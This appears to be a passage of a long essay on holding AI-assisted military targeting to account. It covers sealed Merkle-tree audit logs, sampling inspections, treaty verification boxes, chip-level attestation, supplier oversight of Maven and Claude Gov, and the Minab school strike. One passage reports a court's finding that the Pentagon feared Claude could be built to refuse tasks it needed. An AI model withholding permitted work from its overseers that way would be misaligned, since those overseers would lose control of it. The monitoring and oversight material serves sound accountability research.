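With 1,024 records, this gives 512 hashes on the next level, then 256, and so on until one is left. That last hash, the root, is the seal for the whole set.

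Suppose an inspector holds the root and asks for record 40. The force hands over the record and ten hashes, one from each level. The inspector hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the ten, hashes again, and repeats with the next until the ten are used up. If the final result matches the root, the record was in the set when the force sealed it, and nobody has changed the record since. The inspector sees none of the other 1,023 records. The number of hashes grows only as log₂ of the number of records, so a log with one record for each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would need 14.

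The seal reveals no secrets if the software adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and stores the number with the record. Otherwise, if a record contained only a date, a town and the word "approved", an outsider could hash every plausible combination until one matched the seal.

An inspector general could therefore keep the seal in an ordinary office and go to a secure room to read a sealed record only when there was a reason to. Copies of the 64-character seal could also go to a committee of Congress, a court clerk and an ally, because a president can dismiss inspectors general overnight but can't dismiss everyone who holds a copy.

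However, a hash can't restore a lost file. Hashes of the interrogation tapes that CIA officers destroyed would have shown only that the tapes had existed and whether any copy the agency produced later was genuine.

None of this technology is new. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI, treats Merkle trees and signed roots as established techniques. It concentrates on the more practical problem of how a system can confirm that a record is safely stored before continuing, and how much overhead this adds. It also points out that logging can support human oversight but is not a form of oversight itself.

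### Sixty files

An inspector with a seal can check a random sample, just as a committee of Congress could with strike files. If 5 per cent of the records are defective, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A record might be defective because nobody looked at a second source, or because the review was shorter than the force's own rules require. The inspector has to choose the sample after the force has sealed the set, and count any record the force can't produce as defective. Otherwise, officers could fix or lose the embarrassing files.

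The size of the whole log hardly affects this result, so 60 files would work as well for 13,000 strikes as for 1,000. A sample with no defects would suggest that fewer than 5 per cent of all the records were defective, but among 13,000 strikes that could still be several hundred. Sampling is also likely to miss rare but serious errors. If 13 of the 13,000 strikes followed from a gross error, 60 random files would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including one. To catch these errors, someone has to name the strike and demand its file.

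The biggest weakness of a seal is that it protects only what someone put into the log. If the force never made a record, there is no alteration to detect. If an analyst wrote "second camera checked" without checking it, the hash will preserve the false entry. Even an accurate timer can mislead, since a file may stay open for ten minutes while the analyst does something else. Analysts who learn that inspectors look for short reviews may also leave files open longer.

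Missing records are easier to catch than false ones because air forces count their bombs. Suppose a squadron draws 210 bombs from the store and returns 10. Each of the other 200 should match a strike record, so if there are only 185 records, somebody has to explain the missing 15. Outside investigators could also help, since a bomb fragment from a crater, with a date and place, would be enough for an inspector to ask for the file on that strike.

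Matching works poorly for artillery, which can fire thousands of shells without a separate target for each. It also can't reveal that a record is missing if an analyst rejected the recommendation, because there is no strike to match. And a strike record may leave out the AI, perhaps because the officer who wrote it didn't know that software in another compartment had found the target. An inspector could best catch that omission by comparing the target files with a separate log kept by the computers that ran the models.

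### Gubrud and Altmann's glass box

Two physicists, Gubrud and Altmann, proposed most of this for a different kind of weapon in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted to work out how a treaty could ban weapons that choose their own targets but allow drones that people control remotely. The same drone can often do both, and the switch between the two may be a line of software. No government would let foreigners read that software, and even if one did, it could load a different version after they left. So they suggested checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack.

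In their scheme, the control station saves the video and data the operator saw, the operator's commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes for the operator and the commander responsible, which might be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The state keeps this record. A sealed device computes a hash of it and stores the hash with the time of the order to fire. They called the device a "glass box" because its design would be public, unlike a black box's. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit from time to time to collect the hashes.

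A second glass box would sit on the weapon and log each shot or launch. The control station would send it the hash of the order, so the weapon's log would show that a particular station had contacted it and that the order came before the shot. This is a more exact version of counting bombs, since every launch has to match an order.

An updated version, *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), adds that inspectors would ask for the original records only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, probably within about a year. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or challenge suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a human. Altmann was replying partly to an American commission on AI that had called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their drone attacks,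 and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He admits that nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat.

A thief who stole the inspectors' database would learn when the force attacked and how often, because each hash comes with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes themselves. Government lawyers would invoke the "mosaic" argument, that an adversary could combine the times with other information to work out secrets. A force could avoid revealing the times by giving the inspectors a single Merkle root each day, which is one hash computed from all of that day's records, but the inspectors would then have less proof of the exact order of events.

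Their scheme would need bigger changes to deal with Maven. It is designed to detect attacks that no human ordered, and officials say that a human orders every strike in Iran, so Maven would probably pass every time, even when the analyst took ninety seconds. To be useful for decision support, the log has to start much earlier, with detection, translation and ranking.

Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem and wanted commanders to be able to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Any force that uses Maven as intended would break that rule, because Maven is meant to assess and process data before a commander sees it. A treaty with this standard would therefore ban much of what armies now do, and the states that have bought Maven are unlikely to sign it. The record-keeping could work without the standard. Altmann suggests that states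 could start before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes.

### Checks built into the chip

Newer proposals would put part of the record into the hardware, where it is harder for the force to falsify. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor that tracks what the chip does and can produce statements about it that others can verify. Such a chip might confirm that a certain version of a model had run on certain data, without revealing the model or the data. They think this could work even in military data centres with no outside connection, which would release only short statements of compliance. They also discuss drones whose chips could prove that the drone needs a human in the loop.

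A record from the chip would help expose false log entries that name the wrong model or leave out the AI, but it wouldn't help establish what the analyst did, because a processor can't detect whether the person at the screen is thinking.

Everyone would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie want rival states to design or review the chips together and then test a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand. Testing at that rate would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored chips, by the same arithmetic as for the 60 files.

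They call the use of such chips to constrain military systems "still quite speculative". A state at war might replace such a chip with an ordinary one. It is also unclear how to turn a rule of war into something a chip can check, since a chip can hardly detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more pessimistic about verification. In the Cold War, inspectors could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that no comparable measurement would reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm. They are probably right, but logs have the more modest purpose of letting an inspector check what a program recommended in the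 past, which doesn't require predicting what it will do next.

### What the Pentagon has to buy

A log exists only if somebody orders one. The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is designed for quick, frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the pathway's rules on an imaginary AI program and, for comparison, on a conventional software program. They went through the planning documents a program office must write for a purchase, and checked at each point whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on what makes AI different from other software.

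The rules dealt well with cybersecurity and with building software in modules, but only partly with human oversight. Guidance was weak or absent on tracing a model's behaviour back to its data and design, on training data, and on what to do when a model's performance gets worse. Supplementary documents contain some of the missing guidance, but an office has to find them and decide for itself how they apply. Lugo and Davis recommend a special track for AI within the existing procedure.

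The study covers only rules, so it can't show what Maven records. Katrina Manson heard that such platforms tag every piece of data, and the Pentagon may well get better logs than its rules require. But until Congress passes one of the bills that would require audit records, an office could apparently follow the procedure and still buy targeting software that doesn't keep the entries an inspector would need.

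### Google and Microsoft

The companies that build the software could in principle fill some of these gaps. Google's employees were the first to try. In March 2018 reporters revealed that the company was helping Project Maven analyse drone video, and within weeks more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter demanding that it stop. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. After further protests and some resignations, it decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

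The Google employees who protested helped the public learn that the Pentagon was using AI at the finding step of targeting. But they could not say anything about particular strikes, because Google supplied the software and the military used it. Their protest also made outsiders less likely to learn more, because Palantir took over much of the work and its staff have been much less inclined to protest.

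Microsoft went further in 2025, and its case better shows what a supplier can find out. Early that year, news organisations reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter with an outside firm. In May it said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people there, and that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

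In August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was keeping a huge archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Some of their sources said officers had used it to prepare air strikes. Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from certain storage and AI services.

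Smith said that Microsoft had not read the customer's data but had used its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. These showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it also used AI services. The records confirmed the reporters' claims about the storage, but not what was in the calls or whether they had led to a strike. The May review had missed all this, and the company found it only after journalists with inside sources told it where to look.

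The withdrawal was a real sanction, and few legislatures or courts have imposed anything similar. But The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the archive elsewhere. An army that can change suppliers in a few weeks loses some time and money, and the next supplier may ask fewer questions.

### What Anthropic could see

A company whose model runs on a classified American network has much less information than Microsoft had, because Microsoft ran the servers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail how little Anthropic could see of its model, Claude. The Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, through platforms run by partner companies.

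According to facts the government did not dispute, once Anthropic has delivered a finished model, it can't read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The contract banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban and couldn't directly see whether anyone was breaking it.

Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but the monitor can't block anything. The Pentagon's systems may therefore already contain a record of what people asked the model to do, sorted by how dangerous each request looked. Neither Anthropic nor the public can read this record, but an inspector with a clearance could ask for it.

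Anthropic's inability to see how its software was used became a political issue after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Two sources said that the military had used Claude during the operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was involved, and that the question had caused "real concerns" in the Pentagon.

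Accounts of that question differ. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that an Anthropic official had discussed the raid at a regular meeting with a senior Palantir executive, who took this as disapproval. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said Palantir had told the Pentagon about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed this and said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with any industry partner. The court in California noted that the government's record did not show whether the official had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, raised a moral objection, or meant something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

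If Anthropic did ask, it was most likely because it didn't know. If it didn't ask, it apparently learned of Claude's role from press reports, like everyone else. Either way, Anthropic could not have testified about what Claude did in the raid. Palantir, which builds the platform, was much better placed to do so. By Michael's account, when Palantir learned that another company was asking about an operation, it told its customer.

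### The price of a question

The raid was part of a larger dispute. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up its two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. A memo by Michael justifying the decision listed Anthropic's question about the use of its technology as one of the reasons.

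Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about the label. In August the court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and that the record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could sabotage a model it could no longer access.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The court reasoned that Anthropic may have no switch to turn off a model it has delivered, but it trains each new version, and the military can't use old versions for ever (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over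 Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. But other suppliers now know that officials counted a question about an operation as evidence of a security risk, so few companies with large defence contracts are likely to risk asking one.

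### Who elected the supplier?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Many people who dislike his methods would agree that a company should not have that power. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company may act from commercial interest, fear of its own staff or ignorance of the military situation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in a brief that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

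This is a strong argument against letting a company interfere during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, since no commander should have to call a supplier in the middle of a battle. Amodei has written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

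The argument is weaker against a company that states its limits before it signs a contract, because the government can then buy from someone else, as the court in California pointed out. The argument hardly applies to a supplier that gives evidence. If a Palantir engineer told a cleared inspector which fields Maven records, or how often a detector had failed in tests, the engineer would not be vetoing anything. Officials could still decide as they liked, but they would find it harder to misdescribe their decisions.

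Suppliers exaggerate what their products can do when they want a contract, or a favourable ruling like the one xAI sought with its claims about Grok, and they have strong reason to understate it after a disaster. An inspector would therefore want to check their evidence against the log.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a system that keeps suppliers out of military decisions. A company's model can only give advice. Software under the state's control checks the advice, people review it at fixed points, and only authorised officials can turn it into a decision. The state can replace the model at any time and keeps full logs for later investigation. This fully meets Hegseth's objection, but it leaves every record in the hands of the government that outsiders want to check.

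The supplier could still hold a copy of the daily seal. Palantir or Anthropic would learn nothing about an operation from those sixty-four characters and would gain no say in it. But if a judge asked five years later whether anyone had altered the file on the van, the company could use its copy to help answer.

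## Do enough people know for a secret to come out?

No armed force is known to seal its targeting records, so for now the public depends largely on people who decide to talk. AI affects how many such people there are, but it is not obvious whether it raises or lowers the number.

One argument is that AI leaves fewer people who could reveal a secret, because software now does work that used to occupy hundreds of analysts, any of whom might have had second thoughts and called a reporter. The opposing argument is that AI brings in new people who know about the work, since someone has to write the software, install it and teach soldiers to use it. Many of these people work for companies, as did the Google employees who protested in 2018.

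### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best evidence that AI reduces the number of potential witnesses comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the corps with the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history. The corps matched the cell's performance with about 20 people using Maven.

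The corps did this in exercises, against practice targets, and a real war might need more people. The 20 also don't include everyone who worked on the software. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. An engineer from that project may know more about when the algorithm fails than most of the officers who rely on it. The contractor in charge dropped some companies along the way, but their employees still know what they learned.

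Still, a cell of 20 is easier to keep quiet than its size alone suggests. Commanders can choose 20 people carefully, which they can hardly do with 2,000. If a detail appears in a newspaper, investigators have only 20 suspects, and the same Maven logs that would help an inspector might expose the reporter's source by showing who opened the file.

But each of the 20 may know much more. In 2003 an analyst might have seen one set of pictures and never learned what happened to the target. Maven combines work that used to take eight or nine programs, so one person could follow a van from the first detection to the damage report. If that person copied the records, as Snowden copied the NSA's, the copies could reveal more than hundreds of analysts could from memory.

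### Grimes's model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how the number of people who know a secret affects its chance of coming out. Grimes wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked Moon landing would soon be exposed. His model assumes that N people know the secret, that each has the same small chance p of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak is enough to expose it.

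The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person talks is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes's preferred value for p is 4.09 in a million. His highest estimate is about 60 times greater. The two values give very different chances of exposure in one year:

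| People who know | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 99% |

Grimes puts the chance of exposure over t years at 1 − e^(−tφ). With the lower value of p, the chance over ten years is about 0.08 per cent for 20 people, 8 per cent for 2,000 and 54 per cent for 20,000. On these assumptions, small groups can keep a secret almost indefinitely. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculated that a group of 100 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of exposure in a century.

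If Grimes's model is right, shrinking a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 makes a leak about 100 times less likely. But that assumes p, each person's chance of leaking the secret, stays the same, and Grimes had very little evidence on which to base p.

### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out. For each, he estimated how many people knew and how long they kept quiet, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved for p.

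The lowest value came from PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet communications from American technology companies, which Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had known about it for six years. His second case was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people over 25 years, giving 4.2 in a million). The highest value came from unreliable forensic work at the FBI (500 people over six years). He used the PRISM figure because a low p means a secret would last longer, which favours the people who believe in hoaxes.

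The 30,000 people were the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the number who knew about PRISM might have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher, and a cell of 20 would have a 0.8 per cent chance of exposure each year instead of 0.008 per cent. The PRISM case gives only a rate for the whole agency, about 12 per cent a year, and Grimes calculated p by dividing that rate by a guess at how many people knew.

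Other criticisms suggest that p is too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that Grimes used only secrets that insiders exposed, and that nobody can count the secrets still kept. Including SHAMROCK, the NSA's collection of telegrams, would have lowered the estimate, because it lasted about 30 years and was uncovered by a Senate committee, not a leaker. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study only from 1947, when doctors were withholding penicillin, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years reduces p to about 2.6 in a million, below the value Grimes considered most favorable to conspirators.

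*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out an error in the part of the model that deals with groups whose members die. In some of the curves, the chance that a secret had already been exposed fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point and gave a corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The error doesn't affect the figures above, which assume a constant number of people.

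The number of people who know about a targeting cell's work, though, is likely to grow, because staff who move to another post remember what they did. If a cell of 20 replaced everyone every two and a half years, about 80 people would have worked there within a decade.

### Why people start talking

The model also treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's. Ross doubts this, since people are more likely to stay quiet if their colleagues can threaten them, and someone who has kept a secret for years will probably go on keeping it. One leak can also lead to another, because a reporter who has won one officer's trust can ask for an introduction to the next.

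Six officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine within six months of the start of the Gaza war. Even if 10,000 people had known how the army used it, Grimes's preferred leak rate of 4 in a million per person per year would predict only about 0.02 leakers in that time. Because Lavender is a secret that came out, a general leak rate based on it would be as biased as one based on PRISM. But the case makes it very hard to believe that Grimes's rate applies to every kind of secret.

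The rate at which people reveal a secret probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy, one whose members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Dentith adds that these losses and gains can change with circumstances, for example when a new government takes office. CSIS describes many of the people Katrina Manson interviewed for her book as having been "remarkably tight-lipped" until recently. An analyst who saw no point in approaching a House committee in 2026 may decide it is worthwhile after January, when the majority changes. The risk of prosecution discourages people from coming forward.

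Grimes also assumes that any leak will expose the secret, which is often untrue. Hagen cites Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, who said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported his claim and Congress took an interest, but little came of it. The documents Snowden later leaked proved much more.

The model is therefore a poor guide to when a particular secret will come out. It is more useful for comparing groups of different sizes, but only if their members know similar things and face similar risks, which is not true of Maven's users.

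### A hundred thousand users

The number of people who use Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said it had over 100,000 users by September 2026, about twice as many as in January. The Pentagon is also giving the system to the National Guard Bureau.

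These figures are approximate. In May, Cameron Stanley had put the number of users at over 50,000, while CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A "user" may also be someone with an account who seldom logs in.

With 100,000 people and the lower value of p, Grimes's formula gives about a 34 per cent chance of a leak each year. But Maven's existence is no secret, and most of its users have nothing to reveal about a strike.

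The US Marine Corps is an example of what many Maven users do. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine command, including the reserves, can now have accounts. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training event. The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* (Williamson, 2025) describes how staff who buy supplies have practised with the system.

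A Marine who files a daily report on Maven could tell a journalist what the screen looks like, but not how long an analyst in another command looked at the van outside the warehouse. Probasco notes that Maven can also limit what people see by role and clearance, so two users may see very different information. Polish officers will learn how their own army uses the system that Adamowski says it is buying, but that won't tell them what happened in an American strike.

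### Who knows about one strike

Far fewer people know how a force used the software in a given strike. For the van, they might be the analyst on shift, the officer who approved the attack, the lawyer and a few others. Even if all 20 members of a cell knew, that would be about one person for every 5,000 Maven users. The Pentagon doubled the number of accounts in 2026, but that need not have increased the number of people who know about any one strike.

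Some strikes may have involved AI without anyone knowing it. If software finds a vehicle and its detection reaches the target file without a label, everyone in the cell may believe that a person found it. If Central Command really has "no way of knowing" whether AI was used in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the people who worked on the strike may not know either, in which case they couldn't reveal it even if they wanted to.

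An insider can still be useful without knowing about a specific strike. Anyone who has worked in a targeting cell during a war can describe how long people usually spend on a target and whether their superiors reward speed. This is how B. could describe the 20-second checks on names from Lavender. Such testimony answers the third of the four questions for a whole practice, but not for any particular house.

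The argument about witnesses therefore depends heavily on how many people have worked in such cells, and nobody has published that number for the Iran war. If there were 50 cells of 20 people, 1,000 people would know how the checks were done. Grimes's two values of p would then put the chance of exposure at either 0.4 per cent or 22 per cent a year, a range too wide to show whether exposure is likely.

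### What would settle it

The Pentagon may already have part of the answer. If Maven tags its data as thoroughly as Manson heard, its records should show how many people opened each target file and saw what the software recommended. An inspector could publish the typical number without naming a target. If it were eight, the software would probably have removed most of the people who could reveal a secret, but if it were 300, including company engineers, many would remain.

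Knowing how often such people talk would also help. To measure this, researchers need a set of strikes that did not become known through leaks, or they would repeat Grimes's mistake. Azmat Khan's collection of more than 1,300 civilian-harm assessments, which she obtained through records requests and lawsuits, is a possible start. Researchers could check how many of the strikes it covers had already been described to the press by an insider.

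If they could later do the same for strikes planned with Maven, they could compare the two rates, allowing for the number of people who worked on each strike and for changes in the risk of prosecution. A much lower rate for the Maven strikes would support the view that automation removes witnesses. If the rate did not fall because engineers and contractors were describing how people had checked particular targets, that would support the opposite view. Engineers who could explain only how the product works would not replace witnesses who could describe those checks.

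Only a rough comparison is possible for now. Nine months after the Iran war began, no member of an American targeting cell appears to have said publicly how long people spent checking its targets. Israeli officers described the 20-second checks less than six months into their war. The smaller size of the American cells may partly explain the difference, but the main American campaign also lasted only 38 days, and some people who worked on it may not have decided to talk yet.

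## Can anyone tell what the AI contributed? The Minab school strike

No one from an American targeting cell has publicly described its checks, but people involved in an internal military review have talked anonymously about one strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more civilians than any other American strike of the war. Critics blamed AI within days. GZERO Media uses the strike as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that it was used. Bloomberg has since reported some evidence that it was, so Minab is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about AI's part in a single strike.

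### The morning of 28 February

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood just inside the edge of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though news reports usually call it a girls' school. When the war began that morning, teachers phoned parents to collect their children. Many parents later said the strike came half an hour or less after the first call. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit that room.

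Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 175. Iranian officials gave 168 for weeks, until the Minab prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 in April. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March, and Reuters was still quoting Iranian officials for a similar number in July. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and a UN mission reported the same two figures. Counts based on names are probably the most reliable, and the prosecutor's revised total is one lower than Airwars's count.

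President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible, and Turse wrote a few days later of a "targeting error". In May Admiral Cooper told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", and on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." Yet an American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

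### From old pictures to a recommendation

The first explanation was outdated intelligence. The New York Times reported that the strike relied on seven-year-old imagery, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Reuters also heard that the officials who prepared the target files had apparently used old information.

The age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation. A Washington Post analysis with outside experts, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), used satellite images to show that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. Pictures taken seven years before the strike, in about 2019, should have shown both. Either analysts looked at the pictures and did not recognise a school, or they trusted an even older description of the building.

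*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 18 March 2026) gave a second account, from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a *deliberate target*, chosen long in advance from a list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one in Minab.

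Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple web search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. He may well be right about what a better system could have done, but that is not evidence about the system the military used. His sources mostly described the normal procedure and inferred from it what had probably happened. Chatham House notes a Washington Post report that the school was on an American target list, which supports one part of their account.

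The Los Angeles Times then reported a more specific failure, which The Decoder summarises. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, MIDB. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. A replacement is years late, and congressional auditors had warned about problems with the system in 2020.

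The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it before the first strikes of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started target vetting.

CNN's sources said in July that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran, for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post relayed CNN's reporting in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If the sources are right, "outdated data" is too mild a description, because senior commanders had been warned about the problem and decided not to wait.

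Bloomberg's investigation in September linked the software to the strike. Its sources were involved in the military's internal review, so they are in a better position to know than Albergotti's sources were in March. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. ProPublica had earlier reported that in 2025 Trump officials sidelined the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian deaths.

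Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No published evidence contradicts his assessment.

Most of these accounts are compatible. An analyst's note was in the wrong tool, so the database kept the old label. Maven apparently used that label, and people in a hurry accepted the result. Only Albergotti's headline conflicts with Bloomberg's report, and that disagreement is partly about wording. "Humans are to blame" is a judgement about responsibility, and it can be true even if software recommended the target.

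The word "recommended" is also ambiguous, since a person involved in the review could use it to describe very different roles for the software. Maven might have found the site by itself in a mass of data and proposed it as a new target. It might have moved an entry that had been on Central Command's list for years into the plan for the first day. Or it might only have displayed a list of sites that planners had already selected. The software would have influenced the outcome much more in the first case than in the last. Albergotti's description of a list built over decades makes the first case unlikely.

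In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Air Force Times compared Maven's 60 per cent accuracy at recognising objects with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures probably have little to do with Minab, because no published account of the strike suggests that a program misidentified the school as a barracks from imagery. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained.

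### What investigators and legislators have obtained

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed a war crime. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that the United States had failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a harsher passage, which says that the United States acted "wilfully", in the legal sense that includes recklessness. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

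The mission asked American officials for information and a meeting but received no reply, so its explanation of the cause rests on outside evidence. It noted that credible civil society groups considered outdated intelligence and other failures of verification the most likely cause. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) says the same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to accuse the mission of taking Tehran's side.

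The mission did not need to know about Maven to reach its legal conclusion, because the duty to verify a target applies whatever technology a force uses. An investigation can therefore find a strike illegal without explaining what the software contributed.

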